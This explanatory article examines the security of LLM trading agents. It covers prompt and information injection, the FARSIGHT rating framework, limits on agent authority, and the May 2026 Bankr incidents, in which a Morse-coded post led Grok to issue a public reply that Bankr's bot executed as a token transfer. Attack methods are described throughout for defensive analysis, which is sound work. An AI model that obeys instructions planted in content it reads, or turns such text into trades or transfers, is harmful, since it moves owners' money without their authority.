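# Security and Market Robustness of LLM Trading Agents

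## How an LLM trading agent works

An LLM trading agent is software that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read market information and decide, propose or place trades in shares, options or cryptocurrency. Researchers have built such systems since about 2022, and in 2026 American brokers began to give them access to customer accounts. Some agents only recommend trades, while others have execution authority, which means they can submit orders or move funds without a person approving each action. A mistake by an agent with this authority can lead directly to an unintended trade or transfer.

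Securing an LLM trading agent is partly a computer security problem, because outsiders may trick the program. It is also a market problem, because the agent's orders move the prices that other traders see, and some of those traders profit from its mistakes.

### One decision, from news to order

In their attack study, Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write a single decision as a function. For a given trading day, the agent π takes a market snapshot m and a body of text x and returns four values:

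π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

The snapshot m holds the day's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices, the number of shares traded, and technical indicators, which are figures such as moving averages computed from past prices. The text x contains news, social-media posts, figures on the company's business and sometimes analysts' commentary. The output α is buy, sell or hold, and q is a whole number of shares. The other two outputs, tp and sl, are prices for automatic sell orders. A take-profit order sells once the price rises to tp, and a stop-loss order sells once it falls to sl, to cap a loss.

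Suppose a customer has put $20,000 into an agent's account, and a shoe manufacturer whose shares trade at $50 files its quarterly results. Ordinary software, with no language model in it, collects the filing, the day's headlines and the price table. It combines them with a list of current holdings and the customer's standing instructions (say, never to put more than a quarter of the account into one stock) into one long text, the prompt. The model replies with more text, perhaps a paragraph about sales growth followed by a line in a fixed format: buy, 100 shares, take-profit $56, stop-loss $47. Another ordinary program parses that line and sends an order to the broker.

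A language model only produces text, so it cannot reach a broker by itself. The surrounding program offers it tools, which are functions such as "get price" or "place order", each with a short description in the prompt. In a tool call, the model outputs the name of a function and its arguments, and the program runs the function and adds the result to the prompt. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, the tools at Robinhood, an American retail broker, let an agent read an account's value, positions, balances and order history, and buy and sell stocks. A harmless lookup and a purchase with real money are therefore both tool calls, and they differ only in the function name and arguments.

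After a trade, many agents save a note about it. Agent memory is the store of notes, past decisions and outcomes that the program keeps outside the model and feeds into later prompts. Without it, the model would have no record of earlier calls. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, treats perception, memory, reasoning and execution as the four parts of a loop. This loop distinguishes an agent from the older machine-learning models of quantitative finance, which forecast a price or a return and left the trading to other software or to people. By the survey's count, 80 of the studies both describe a system that produces tradable actions and test those actions in a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or a live market.

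A backtest replays a strategy on historical prices to see what it would have earned. Backtests are easy to run and repeat, but historical prices do not respond to the orders under test, so a backtest cannot show whether an agent would disturb the market it trades in. A backtest can also overstate an agent's performance if it omits transaction costs or does not split the data chronologically. Xia and colleagues found explicit transaction costs in only 47 of the 80 studies and a chronological split in 50.

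### From the order to the price

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price. Suppose the shoe manufacturer's book shows 60 shares on sale at $50.00, another 40 at $50.05 and more at $50.10. The agent's order for 100 shares, at whatever price is available, takes everything at the two lower prices. The customer pays an average of $50.02 a share, and the cheapest remaining offer is now $50.10. Price impact is the change in price per share bought or sold. Here the price rose ten cents over 100 shares, so the impact is a tenth of a cent per share. An order for 100 shares barely affects the price of a heavily traded stock, but a modest order moves the price of a thinly traded one. If a few hundred agents send the same order at the same moment, they affect the price as one large trader would.

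Traders can also profit from falling prices by short selling. They borrow shares, sell them, and later buy the same number back to return to the lender. If the price has dropped in between, they keep the difference. In the first months of agent trading on Robinhood, agents could place only "long" equity orders, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, so they could buy shares and sell them again but could not short them. This restriction does not apply to anyone who trades against the agents.

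A broker can hold a stop-loss as a standing order that triggers whatever the agent does next. In the formula above, however, the model itself chooses the stop-loss level, sl, so a text that influences the decision to buy can also influence that level. Few published designs back sl with a limit in separate software.

### One call or a committee

The agent that Wang and Saxena attack in their news study is about as simple as a trading agent can be. It consists of 130 lines of Python around one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. Most academic designs divide the work among several roles. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a companion preprint (Wang and Saxena, 2026), rates 15 academic designs under a framework called FARSIGHT. The recent designs it describes share a pattern of analyst, researcher, manager and trader roles.

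A role is usually just a separate prompt, often to the same model. One analyst prompt receives the headlines, another the price history, and a third the company's accounts. Researcher prompts take the analysts' summaries and develop the case for and against the stock. A manager or risk prompt compares the proposed trade with the current holdings, and a trader prompt issues the final buy, sell or hold. Text from each stage goes into the next, so a false claim in a headline can reach the trader prompt as part of an internal summary that may no longer identify the claim's source.

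The FARSIGHT study also distinguishes trader agents from alpha miners. "Alpha" is traders' term for a return above the market's, and an alpha miner searches text and figures for signals that predict it. The miner often supplies those signals to a trader agent, so it can influence orders without placing them.

Committees of LLM agents are slower than a single call because their stages wait for one another's text. Wang and Saxena put the decision time of TradingAgents, a multi-role design that Xiao and colleagues published in 2024, at more than 240 seconds. That is tolerable for a system that trades once a day in a calm market, but too long in a sudden fall. Wang and Saxena consider about 10 seconds a sufficient reaction time for daily trading. The 240-second figure describes only one design, and a faster model would shorten it, but a committee would still take longer than a single call.

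Speed is also the reason Wang and Saxena give for testing a single-call agent. They argue that news loses its trading value within minutes, so a compact agent on a cheap model is the realistic choice for a retail trader. The argument is plausible, but it is based on incentives rather than data on what retail traders actually run.

### Older kinds of automated trading

Computers placed orders long before language models existed. In rule-based algorithmic trading, programmers write the conditions for each trade into code. For example, a program might buy when the average price of the last 50 days rises above that of the last 200, and sell when it falls below. The rule may be bad, but its owners can read it and test it on any input they like, and they know that a news headline cannot alter it unless someone wrote code to process headlines.

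An LLM agent's behaviour depends on the wording of the entire prompt rather than on a rule that someone can read. Developers can make it more repeatable by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Wang and Saxena use this setting to obtain a fixed reference decision for each stock. However, repeatable behaviour on one prompt reveals little about how the agent will respond to another, and nobody can list in advance all the news items that would lead it to sell. The same flexibility makes the design attractive, because the agent can act on a merger announcement or court ruling whose form no programmer foresaw.

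High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading at extreme speed, often on computers in the same building as the exchange's own. It requires a reaction time below 0.1 milliseconds, according to the FARSIGHT study. TradingAgents' 240 seconds is at least 2.4 million times as long. Some of the literature uses the label loosely, and the FARSIGHT study itself lists high-frequency trading among the applications of LLM agents, with the academic design QuantAgent as the example. A system that must wait for a large language model's output on each decision cannot react within a tenth of a millisecond. Such an agent can interpret the news, but faster machines may already have traded on the first price movement by the time it finishes.

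### Instructions hidden in the reading matter

Rule-based programs keep their code separate from their data, but a language model receives its owner's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instruction.

In the shoe manufacturer example, the customer asks the agent to summarise a press release. A prankster has added an instruction at the foot of the release for any AI system to end its summary with the word "pineapple". If the summary ends with "pineapple", the injection has worked. This injection is indirect because the instruction was in content that the agent retrieved. If the prankster had gained access to the agent's input box and typed the instruction there, the injection would have been direct. In a trading agent, the planted instruction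 might concern a position limit or a restricted stock.

A false report that the company's chief executive has resigned belongs to a different class, called information injection. It contains only something that looks like evidence and no instructions, so a filter that searches for commands will find none.

### Products that trade and prototypes that do not

Large-scale retail use is recent. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated brokerage account (Robinhood, 2026). The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents call tools that other companies publish. An agent can place orders without the customer's input on each one, and it can spend only the money that the customer has moved into the dedicated account. But it can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood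 accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. A Robinhood vice-president told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted early adopters to bring their own tools, and the first offering was aimed mainly at technically skilled users.

Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information. The count had passed 150,000 by 29 September, when Robinhood (2026) announced a second product, an agent inside its own app. That is equal to about half of one percent of the 28.7 million funded customers that Robinhood (2026) reported for the end of September. A later guide by the comparison site Finder gives Robinhood's count as about 200,000 customers, with more than $1.6 billion in trading volume. That volume is small by the standards of the American stock market and averages roughly $8,000 per customer. Because volume counts every trade, an account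 could reach that average by turning over the same $1,000 eight times.

TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) gives a company figure of nearly 30 million tool queries a day, or about 200 per account. A minimal test agent makes only one call a day. Most of the 200 queries are presumably lookups, but each result adds to the text the model has to read.

It is unclear how many of these agents hold execution authority in the strict sense. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes trade approvals as on by default for the in-app agent and lists continuous or scheduled trading as a coming feature. Finder reports that approvals for outside agents had not yet reached every customer, and an outside agent can trade without confirmation if its owner has told it to. The account totals do not separate customers who approve every order from customers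 who approve none.

Other firms are moving the same way, though the evidence is thinner. Wang and Saxena name Interactive Brokers and Public.com as brokers that followed Robinhood. According to Finder, however, Public and SoFi keep the AI inside their own apps, while Webull accepts outside agents and also lets them trade futures. The FARSIGHT study counts RockAlpha and Composer among LLM agents that manage real capital, and also lists Nof1.ai, which serves retail users. Finder describes SoFi's Composer as a rules-based tool that carries out strategies the customer has already reviewed. If both mean the same product, any total of "LLM trading agents in use" depends on how one defines the term.

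Cryptocurrency assistants differ in whether they can transfer assets. Finder reports that Robinhood's agents are now allowed to place cryptocurrency orders but not to transfer, stake or lend the coins. Some assistants built for blockchains can send assets elsewhere, and Wang and Saxena cite an attack by Patlan and colleagues that steered such agents into making unauthorised transfers.

Most of the security research concerns academic prototypes. Of the 15 academic designs in the FARSIGHT study, seven have public code, and none of the seven releases can send an order to a broker. They output a decision, which a backtest or simulator scores. An attack on such a prototype shows that text can change a decision, but whether a trade would have followed depends on the software and permissions around the model. Software that connects a model to a broker is easy to find. The open-source project behind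 FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* offers backtests, paper trading with simulated money, and live orders in a real Robinhood account. By default, a live run does everything except send the orders, and the server's operator decides whether to enable that step.

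## Why general surveys of agent security leave trading uncovered

Several surveys catalogue the attacks that researchers have found against LLM agents, and most of those attacks would also work on a trading agent. Wang and Saxena observe that these surveys cover attacks and defences for LLM agents in general, and argue that the surveys miss some of what can go wrong in a market. The surveys' threat models (descriptions of who attacks and with what access) and the field's benchmarks mostly concern harm to the attacked agent, often in a single task. But a trading agent places irreversible orders, faces attackers who can profit directly from the market, and can harm strangers by moving prices.

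In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey agents that pay, buy and trade on their own. They write that research on LLM security often treats finance as one more use case and overlooks irreversible transactions and systemic risk. Xia and colleagues note that general surveys of agent design do not cover order execution or slippage, the gap between the price a trader expects and the price the order gets. Their point is about surveys of architecture, so it supports the security argument only indirectly.

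### How general surveys sort attacks

Wang and Saxena describe general security surveys as not specific to any field, and give as examples one by Kim, Guo and Song and another by Raza and colleagues. Their comparison table marks both surveys as including a threat model, but neither as covering trading agents or harm that spreads beyond a compromised agent. A newer survey, *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026), is an August preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It sorts attacks into three groups: those that work through what the agent reads and the tools it picks, those that work through its plans, memory or underlying model, and those that work through its dealings with other agents. It groups attacks that cross these boundaries by where they first or mainly take hold. The groups follow the parts of an agent and would be the same whatever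 its job, so this survey also fits Wang and Saxena's description.

Their claim about harm is less accurate. The survey records whether each attack's effects propagate and covers attacks designed to spread. In Prompt Infection, for example, a malicious instruction makes each agent copy the instruction into its output for the next agent. In other work the survey reviews, honest agents accept a coherent but false account and pass it on.

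The benchmarks are also more varied than Wang and Saxena suggest. Their main example, AgentDojo, fits their description. It plants instructions in the data an agent handles during office tasks and tests whether the agent follows them. But the survey also describes ACIArena, which uses 1,356 cases to test how injected content spreads through six multi-agent systems. The survey's discussion of domain-specific benchmarks covers privacy, browsers, smartphones, web tasks and unsafe code, but includes none for trading.

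In all of these cases, the harm spreads through a channel that connects the agents, such as messages, shared memory or the output of a common tool. The survey's running example is a company's automated defence against hackers. An attacker intercepts a message that recommends isolating one computer and changes it to recommend blocking a whole section of the network, so the next agent takes healthy servers offline. An administrator can stop the attack by securing or cutting that channel. Trading agents with unrelated owners may be connected only by the market price, which nobody can cut off without pausing the market.

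### What trading adds

Of the three additions, finality is the weakest argument for treating trading separately. Suppose the agent in the shoe-manufacturer example sells its 100 shares at $46 because of a false report, and the price then returns to $50. It can buy the shares back, but for $400 more than it received. That loss is final, but so is the loss from a deleted file or a leaked document, and general surveys already cover irreversible actions. *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents*, for example, reviews a defence that checks the user's intent before any irreversible action. Trading differs mainly in how quickly an action becomes final, because an order can execute before anyone has looked at it.

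A stronger reason to study trading agents separately is how the attacker gets paid. A thief who tricks a payment agent has to get the money into an account he controls. Someone who short-sells a company's stock and then plants a damaging report needs no access to the victim's account, because he profits from ordinary trades in the open market. General threat models tend to focus on what an attacker can access. For a trading agent, an analyst also has to consider what positions the attacker might already hold.

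Trading adds a kind of harm that has no close counterpart in general surveys, which is harm through prices. A compromised agent's sales lower the price. Other agents and people see the lower price and sell too, which is reasonable given what they can observe. Wang and Saxena call this propagation without compromise. Defences that find and isolate infected agents cannot stop it, because the agents that spread it are working as designed.

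The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Wang and Saxena's. General surveys describe fairly well how an attacker can get into a trading agent, and they cover attacks that spread through messages. They give little coverage to consequences that spread through prices, or to how an uncompromised agent behaves when a market suddenly falls. Wang and Saxena argue that an attacker can cause such a fall, with false news or with trades in a thinly traded stock, and then profit from agents that handle it badly. If that is feasible, poor handling of a crash is a security weakness as well as a reliability problem, and belongs in a security survey.

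### False news and prompt injection

A sceptic might say that the supposedly new attacks are old ones renamed. A forged headline, like an indirect prompt injection, reaches the agent through content it retrieves. Wang and Saxena's own table lends this objection some support by listing the forged headline as the trading version of the generic threat "indirect prompt injection via retrieved content".

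General surveys, too, cover more than hidden commands. *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* includes attacks on the evidence that automated fact-checkers use. In one of its examples, an attacker publishes a forged but technically plausible report that a company's own server is part of a criminal network. The security agent stores the claim as knowledge and later blocks the server. This is information injection, the same kind of attack as the false story about the shoe manufacturer.

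General surveys do already have a category for false evidence, as the objection holds, but that does not settle which defence works. A filter for planted instructions would catch a hidden order to ignore the position limit but would pass a false report of a fraud investigation. An agent's owner who treats forged news as ordinary prompt injection is therefore likely to choose the wrong defence. Mao and colleagues point out another problem with filtering in finance: an aggressive filter may mistake a headline about a "crash" for an attack and discard market information that the agent needs.

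### Existing work on finance

Another objection is that researchers have already filled the gap. Mao and colleagues come closest to doing so. Their paper is an SoK (systematization of knowledge), a form of survey common in computer security. It draws on 142 papers, protocol documents, industry reports and incident records, and groups threats under agent integrity, transaction authorisation, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance.

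The main contribution of Mao and colleagues' paper is a list of 12 attack paths that cross from one layer of a system to another. They listed the layers, including reasoning, tools, custody of funds, settlement and compliance, and asked for each ordered pair whether a compromise in the first layer could cause harm in the second while bypassing the second layer's own defences. In one path, a corrupted tool feeds the model a false price, and the model reasons correctly from it to a bad trade. In another, the model decides correctly, but the tool changes the order afterwards. Checking the data helps against the false price but not against the altered order, which requires comparing the decision with the order actually sent. In a slower path, a price feed drifts slightly each day, so no single trade looks odd while errors in the portfolio build up. The evidence for the paths is uneven, and Mao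 and colleagues call two of the 12 more speculative.

Mao and colleagues also describe the market problem that general surveys omit. Agents built on similar models may react alike, so an attacker can craft one signal that moves many of them. They observe that authorisation checks on each agent cannot prevent this, because every individual trade may be within the agent's permitted scope. They call for automatic halts at the portfolio and exchange levels, and for rules requiring large fleets of agents to use a variety of models.

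Wang and Saxena's table nevertheless gives this paper no credit for robustness under market stress. That looks too harsh, because the table's key gives a partial mark for any topic a work discusses, and the paper at least discusses this one by proposing trading halts.

Most of the gaps Mao and colleagues leave are specific to share trading. They concentrate on blockchains and on protocols through which agents pay for services. They compare eight protocols and interfaces and mark market manipulation as outside the intended scope of four, including the Model Context Protocol, the standard that Robinhood uses to connect outside agents. They also do not rate individual trading designs or measure how a group of agents affects a price.

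They also find gaps in the available tests. AgentDojo and ASB, another general benchmark, omit the finance-specific attacks. The newer TraderBench and CAIA model adversaries more realistically but do not fully cover trust between agents or compliance. Researchers have also tested attacks on trading agents, but each experiment covers only one system or a few. The security of LLM agents in finance has therefore received some study, but general surveys leave trading out. A smaller gap remains in the finance literature, which rarely compares many trading designs against the same criteria.

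### How far general security engineering goes

The most serious objection is that even if all of this is true, trading doesn't need its own theory. Computer security has long relied on a few general principles. Least privilege means that each component gets only the permissions it needs. Separating instructions from data keeps a document from acting as a command. Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts what it may influence. If an agent's builders applied these principles properly, the argument goes, it would not matter much whether the agent traded shares or booked flights.

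*A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* reviews ACE, a design that shows the strength and limits of this approach. ACE first derives an abstract plan from the user's request alone, before untrusted content can affect it. It then fills in the details with outside material, checks the flow of information, and runs the components in isolation from one another. For the shoe manufacturer, the plan might be to read the day's news and then buy, sell or hold up to 100 shares. A malicious web page could not add "transfer the cash elsewhere", because the plan has no such step. But the plan by design lets the news determine whether to buy, sell or hold, so a forged report could still change that decision.

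A stricter rule could forbid untrusted text from influencing any order. This would block the forgery but also every true headline, and reading the news was the reason for putting a language model in the system. A rule that admits only trusted publishers is more practical, but it fails when someone hijacks a trusted publisher's account.

The table applies the general principles to six failures. The verdicts follow from how the controls work and do not come from an experiment.

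| Failure | Would general controls stop it? |
|---|---|
| Hidden text tells the agent to buy a restricted stock | Yes, if software outside the model rejects orders for that stock |
| Hidden text tells the agent to send money elsewhere | Yes, if the agent has no permission to transfer funds |
| A tool changes the size of an order after the decision | Yes, if software compares the order with the recorded decision |
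| A false report leads the agent to sell | No; permissions only limit how much it can sell |
| Hundreds of agents sell the same stock within minutes | No; each sale is within its owner's permissions |
| The price collapses while the model is still producing its answer | Only if someone has added a rule that watches the price |

The remedies for the last three are also ordinary software, including a check for a second source, a cap on positions and a halt that does not wait for the model. Wang and Saxena themselves say that builders should treat trading limits as security boundaries in the systems-security sense. A defender of the general approach could therefore reasonably argue that these controls are further applications of it.

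A builder cannot, however, learn from the general principles which quantity to watch, how fast the control must act or what it should do when it triggers. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, a stop-loss that would be sensible for one account made price falls worse when hundreds of agents used one. Analysing a single agent's permissions would not reveal this effect. They also regard it as an open engineering problem to build a halt with a guaranteed maximum delay, rules a regulator can read and inputs that cannot carry injected text. Builders can use the general toolkit for trading, provided someone who understands markets sets it up.

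### The FARSIGHT framework

Wang and Saxena developed FARSIGHT (Financial Agent Robustness and Security Investigation and Global Holistic Taxonomy) to supply the missing market analysis. It is a set of criteria for judging a published design, applied by reading a paper rather than attacking a running program. The criteria cover three attack surfaces (places where an attacker can act) and four phases of a market crisis.

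The surface furthest from the agent is its information sources, where the attacker can forge, delay or selectively alter what outside feeds deliver but cannot touch the agent's prompts or model. The next surface is the agent's own logic, where the attacker inserts text to override instructions, misuse tools or plant entries in memory. FARSIGHT rates these three attacks separately. Most agent benchmarks stop before the remaining surface, where the attacker already controls one or more agents and uses them to mislead other agents or to place trades that others react to.

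The four phases are foresight, reaction, containment and recovery. Foresight means watching for warning signs, such as a jump in the VIX, an index of the volatility that traders expect in American shares. Reaction requires a design that can stop risky orders without waiting for the model's output. Containment covers caps on losses and positions, and recovery covers what happens afterwards, such as whether the system recalibrates before it resumes trading. Wang and Saxena matched the phases to the detect, respond and recover functions in the cybersecurity framework from NIST, the American standards agency. This match supports the view that the phases are ordinary incident handling applied to a market.

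### How Wang and Saxena rated the designs

Wang and Saxena looked for designs in preprints and papers from leading security and machine-learning conferences, and followed citations in both directions. They found 127 candidate papers. Two reviewers excluded 87 based on title and abstract, then read the other 40 in full. They excluded another 25, such as surveys, benchmarks and simulations, that described no system that makes decisions with some autonomy. This left the 15 designs in the study. The search favoured some venues over others, and Wang and Saxena name three trading agents it left out: HedgeAgents, CryptoTrade and FinVision.

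Two human experts then gave each design no, partial or full credit on nine criteria, using a checklist of what the paper had to show. For full credit on information sources, a design must record where each item came from and require a second source before acting. Voting, ranking or debate among the agent's roles earns partial credit, as do curated or simulated inputs. No design got full credit on this criterion, eight got partial credit and seven got no credit. Partial credit for debate is arguably generous, since Wang and Saxena concede that such mechanisms mostly filter out noise and disagreement, not deliberate falsehoods.

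The 15 designs received 60 ratings across the four phases, of which 39 gave no credit and none gave full credit. They also received 75 ratings for attack surfaces. Nine of these gave full credit, in each case because the design lacked the surface rather than actively defended it. For instance, a system that keeps no long-term memory scores well on memory attacks.

Wang and Saxena describe the checklist as deterministic, leaving no room for subjective judgement. Yet when they had an LLM rate the same designs, it disagreed with the human ratings on 53% of the judgements. They conclude that rating designs still needs human expertise. The disagreement may also mean that applying the checklist takes more interpretation than they suggest.

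Wang and Saxena ran a second check on the seven designs with public code. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, examine each release three times and cite the file and line behind every finding. They also used a conventional pattern search to find code that sends orders, runs other programs, stores data or enforces limits. The three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings, and the disagreements were settled with a separate reading of the cited lines.

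Ratings based on the code matched ratings based on the papers in 39 of 63 cases. The code scored better in 21 of the other 24, but in ten of those 21 only because the released software cannot send orders to a broker. That advantage disappears once somebody connects the software to an account. The three cases in which the code scored worse are all from QuantAgent, whose release lacks the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. The audit also found weaknesses that the papers do not mention, including unsafe handling of stored memory.

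A design got no credit for a control that its paper did not show, so the running system might still have it. The auditing model saw the human ratings before it began, and Wang and Saxena acknowledge that this may have pulled its findings towards those ratings. The match between code and paper falls from 39 to 31 of 63 if partial evidence counts for nothing. Wang and Saxena sent the ratings to each of the 15 designs' first authors, but only StockAgent's replied, accepting that the design did not account for these issues.

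The claim that FARSIGHT fills a gap also calls for caution. Wang and Saxena compare their study with 29 others on six features, and only theirs gets full marks on all six. However, they chose the features and awarded the marks themselves, and the features closely match their study's aims. The table is a useful guide to the literature but weak evidence that one framework is better than another.

### Trading and other high-stakes fields

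Wang and Saxena also compare trading with six other fields in which agents can do serious damage. They rate each field low, medium or high on six properties:

- whether actions are irreversible
- whether adversaries write the agent's inputs
- how fast harm arrives
- how strongly the agent's actions affect others
- how well harm hides in normal variation
- whether safety depends on the model alone

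Only trading rates high on all six properties. Cryptocurrency rates high on five and medium on how hard harm is to detect. Blockchain transfers are final, and automated traders can exploit a pending transaction within one block. Software engineering rates high on four properties, since outsiders write much of what a coding agent reads and other developers use the code it produces. Payments rate low on dependence on the model because transaction limits, authentication and fraud checks apply whether a person or an agent makes the payment.

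The ratings are Wang and Saxena's judgement from published evidence, and their choice of properties favours the result. They introduce the six as the properties that make trading agents dangerous, so trading would be expected to rate high on each. They also restate their criteria for hospitals, law firms and software teams, where many of the controls have close equivalents. For example, a hospital's ordering system can block an excessive dose whatever the prescriber intended. These parallels suggest that trading is an extreme case of a wider problem rather than a separate one.

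The high rating for dependence on the model also describes current academic designs, and products may differ. For example, Robinhood's dedicated accounts cap what an outside agent can spend, and no text the agent reads can raise that cap.

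## Authority to place orders and move money

How much a bad decision can cost depends largely on what the agent can do with the account. Even a fairly reliable agent could lose everything in a wallet through a single failure if it has permission to empty it, whereas an agent with poor judgement does little direct harm if it has no access to money.

Mao and colleagues sort financial agents into four levels of autonomy. A Level 0 agent only advises. At Level 1, the agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction, and people approve the exceptions. At Level 2, people set policies and review the results periodically, and at Level 3 they set only high-level goals and constraints. These levels describe how closely people supervise an agent, which is only part of what determines a loss. A Level 3 agent confined to a $500 account can do less damage than a Level 1 agent whose pre-approved transactions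 include large withdrawals. Sorting agents by what they can do with the money is more useful for estimating losses.

### Degrees of authority

An agent with the least authority can only give advice. When Robinhood opened its accounts to agents in May 2026, ChatGPT's new financial features could analyse a user's finances but could not trade, according to The Decoder. At the next level, an agent can draft an order for a person to approve. Interactive Brokers launched a connection to Claude in the same week as Robinhood's product, and The Daily Upside's *Robinhood's New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors* reports that the user must review every order it generates.

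An agent has execution authority once it can trade within an account without asking for approval. Some accounts also let it trade with borrowed money (leverage). An agent with the most authority can withdraw funds or sign transfers. On a blockchain, a secret number called a private key authorises transfers from a wallet. Anyone who has the key, or can get software to use it, can send the wallet's contents anywhere.

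| Authority | Worst single action | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Bad advice, which costs nothing unless the owner acts on it | Yes, by ignoring it |
| Drafting an order for approval | A harmful order that the owner approves | Yes, until approval; then as for any other trade |
| Trading within an account | Putting the whole balance into something that becomes worthless | Only with a new trade at the new price |
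| Trading with borrowed money | A position that loses more than the balance and leaves a debt | Only at the new price, and the lender may force a sale first |
| Withdrawing or signing transfers | Sending everything to a stranger | Sometimes for a bank transfer; on a blockchain, usually only if the recipient returns it |

Short selling belongs with borrowed money in this table, even if the account holds plenty of cash. Someone who buys a share can lose no more than its purchase price, but a short seller's loss grows as long as the price keeps rising.

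### Reversing a trade or a transfer

A customer who regrets a purchase can only sell the shares to someone else at the current price. Exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but this power is narrow. American exchanges use it for obvious mistakes in terms such as price or quantity, generally require a prompt request, and consider how far the trade was from the prevailing price. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within the hour. The exchanges afterwards cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the fall, so a sale at a 40% discount was not reversed.

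An exchange will rarely cancel a trade because of an LLM agent's mistake. If a false report leads the agent to buy shares at the market price, the order is valid and the price is correct at that moment. The mistake is in the agent's reasoning, which the exchange does not review.

A settled blockchain transfer is harder to reverse. Many computers keep copies of the same ledger, and once they confirm a transfer, no operator can normally cancel it. Some token issuers can freeze coins, but otherwise the sender depends on the recipient's goodwill, public pressure or the police. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) describes a customer who asked Bankr, a cryptocurrency trading assistant, about missing funds. The assistant replied that the balances were already zero and that confirmed transactions could not be reversed.

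Swapping one token for another on a blockchain is as final as transferring tokens to a stranger, but after a swap the owner still has the second token and can sell it.

### The same mistake in three accounts

Suppose the customer with $20,000 has told her agent never to put more than a quarter of the account into one stock. The instruction exists only in the prompt. A false report of a takeover bid leads the agent to ignore the instruction and buy as many shares of the shoe manufacturer as the account allows, at $50 each. The company denies the report overnight, and the stock opens at $35.

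Without leverage, the agent has bought 400 shares that are now worth $14,000, so the customer has lost $6,000. If software outside the model had enforced her instruction, the agent could have bought only 100 shares and she would have lost $1,500.

With fourfold leverage, the agent buys 1,600 shares for $80,000, of which $60,000 is borrowed. At $35 the shares are worth $56,000. The $24,000 loss wipes out the customer's whole deposit and leaves her owing $4,000, before interest. A broker would normally sell the shares before the debt exceeded their value, but it cannot do so when the price drops while the market is closed. Fourfold leverage is more than a typical American account allows for shares held overnight, but futures and cryptocurrency exchanges often allow more.

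If the agent can withdraw money but has no leverage, a false message can cost the customer the full $20,000 without any change in the share price. The message might claim that the account is under attack and that the money must move to a "safe" address. The agent makes the same mistake of committing everything because of one false text. But the customer has no shares left to sell, and waiting for the market to recover will not help.

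### Grok's reply and the Bankr transfer

The first of two incidents at Bankr in May 2026 shows how an agent can end up with withdrawal rights that nobody meant to give it. Bankr accepts commands in ordinary language, including in public posts on the social network X, and carries them out on the Base blockchain. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and one of these belonged to Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers questions publicly on X. On 4 May, Bankr sent 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token, from Grok's wallet to a stranger.

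CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts on X. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok decoded it in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot with a request to send the tokens. The bot processed the reply as a command from the wallet's owner. CryptoSlate could not examine the original message, which was no longer online, so the Morse code detail depends on other users' descriptions. CryptoSlate values the tokens at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* at about $174,000.

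A membership token in Grok's wallet had first expanded the wallet's transfer privileges. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent the token, but CryptoSlate reports that it was already there. If BeInCrypto is right, an outsider could increase the wallet's authority by sending it a token, which is arguably a more serious flaw than Grok's decoding of the message.

This was indirect prompt injection spread across two systems. Grok produced only text, and Bankr's software turned that text into a payment. Bankr's developer, who posts as 0xDeployer, said an earlier version had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack. The block was missing from a later rewrite, and Bankr added a stronger one after the theft.

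According to 0xDeployer, 80% of the funds came back, and Bankr would discuss the rest with DRB's community. A group called the DRB Task Force disputed this account, saying the attacker offered to return the 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details. The recovery is weak evidence that owners can get blockchain transfers back, since a more careful thief might have stayed anonymous.

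The loss was possible because a public post could trigger a transfer of any amount from Grok's wallet to any address. A list of approved recipients or a low limit on each transaction would have blocked the transfer. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, a help page available in August 2026, gives default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. If those limits had applied to Grok's wallet in May, Bankr would have rejected the transfer, and the attacker could have taken at most $500 a day.

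Optional controls were less likely to help. 0xDeployer said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so there may have been no one to turn them on. Default permissions therefore matter most for a wallet that software creates automatically. Bankr also offered read-only access, but Bankr's *Safety & Access Control* describes it as a setting on the keys that outside programs use to connect, so it would not have stopped a command that arrived through X.

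### The 14 Bankr wallets

Bankr's second incident came two weeks later, and some news reports confuse it with the first. On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It suspended transactions and promised to reimburse all losses, but did not give a cause in its announcement.

The next day Yu Xian, a co-founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, wrote that the attack appeared to target the interaction between Grok and Bankr's bot. The Merkle (2026) reproduces his post, which quotes a reply from Bankr's X account describing "a social engineering exploit targeting the trust layer between automated agents". This account publishes both company announcements and the bot's answers to users, so the reply may be a company finding or text that a language model produced when someone asked what had happened. Xian's explanation is weaker evidence if it relies on that reply.

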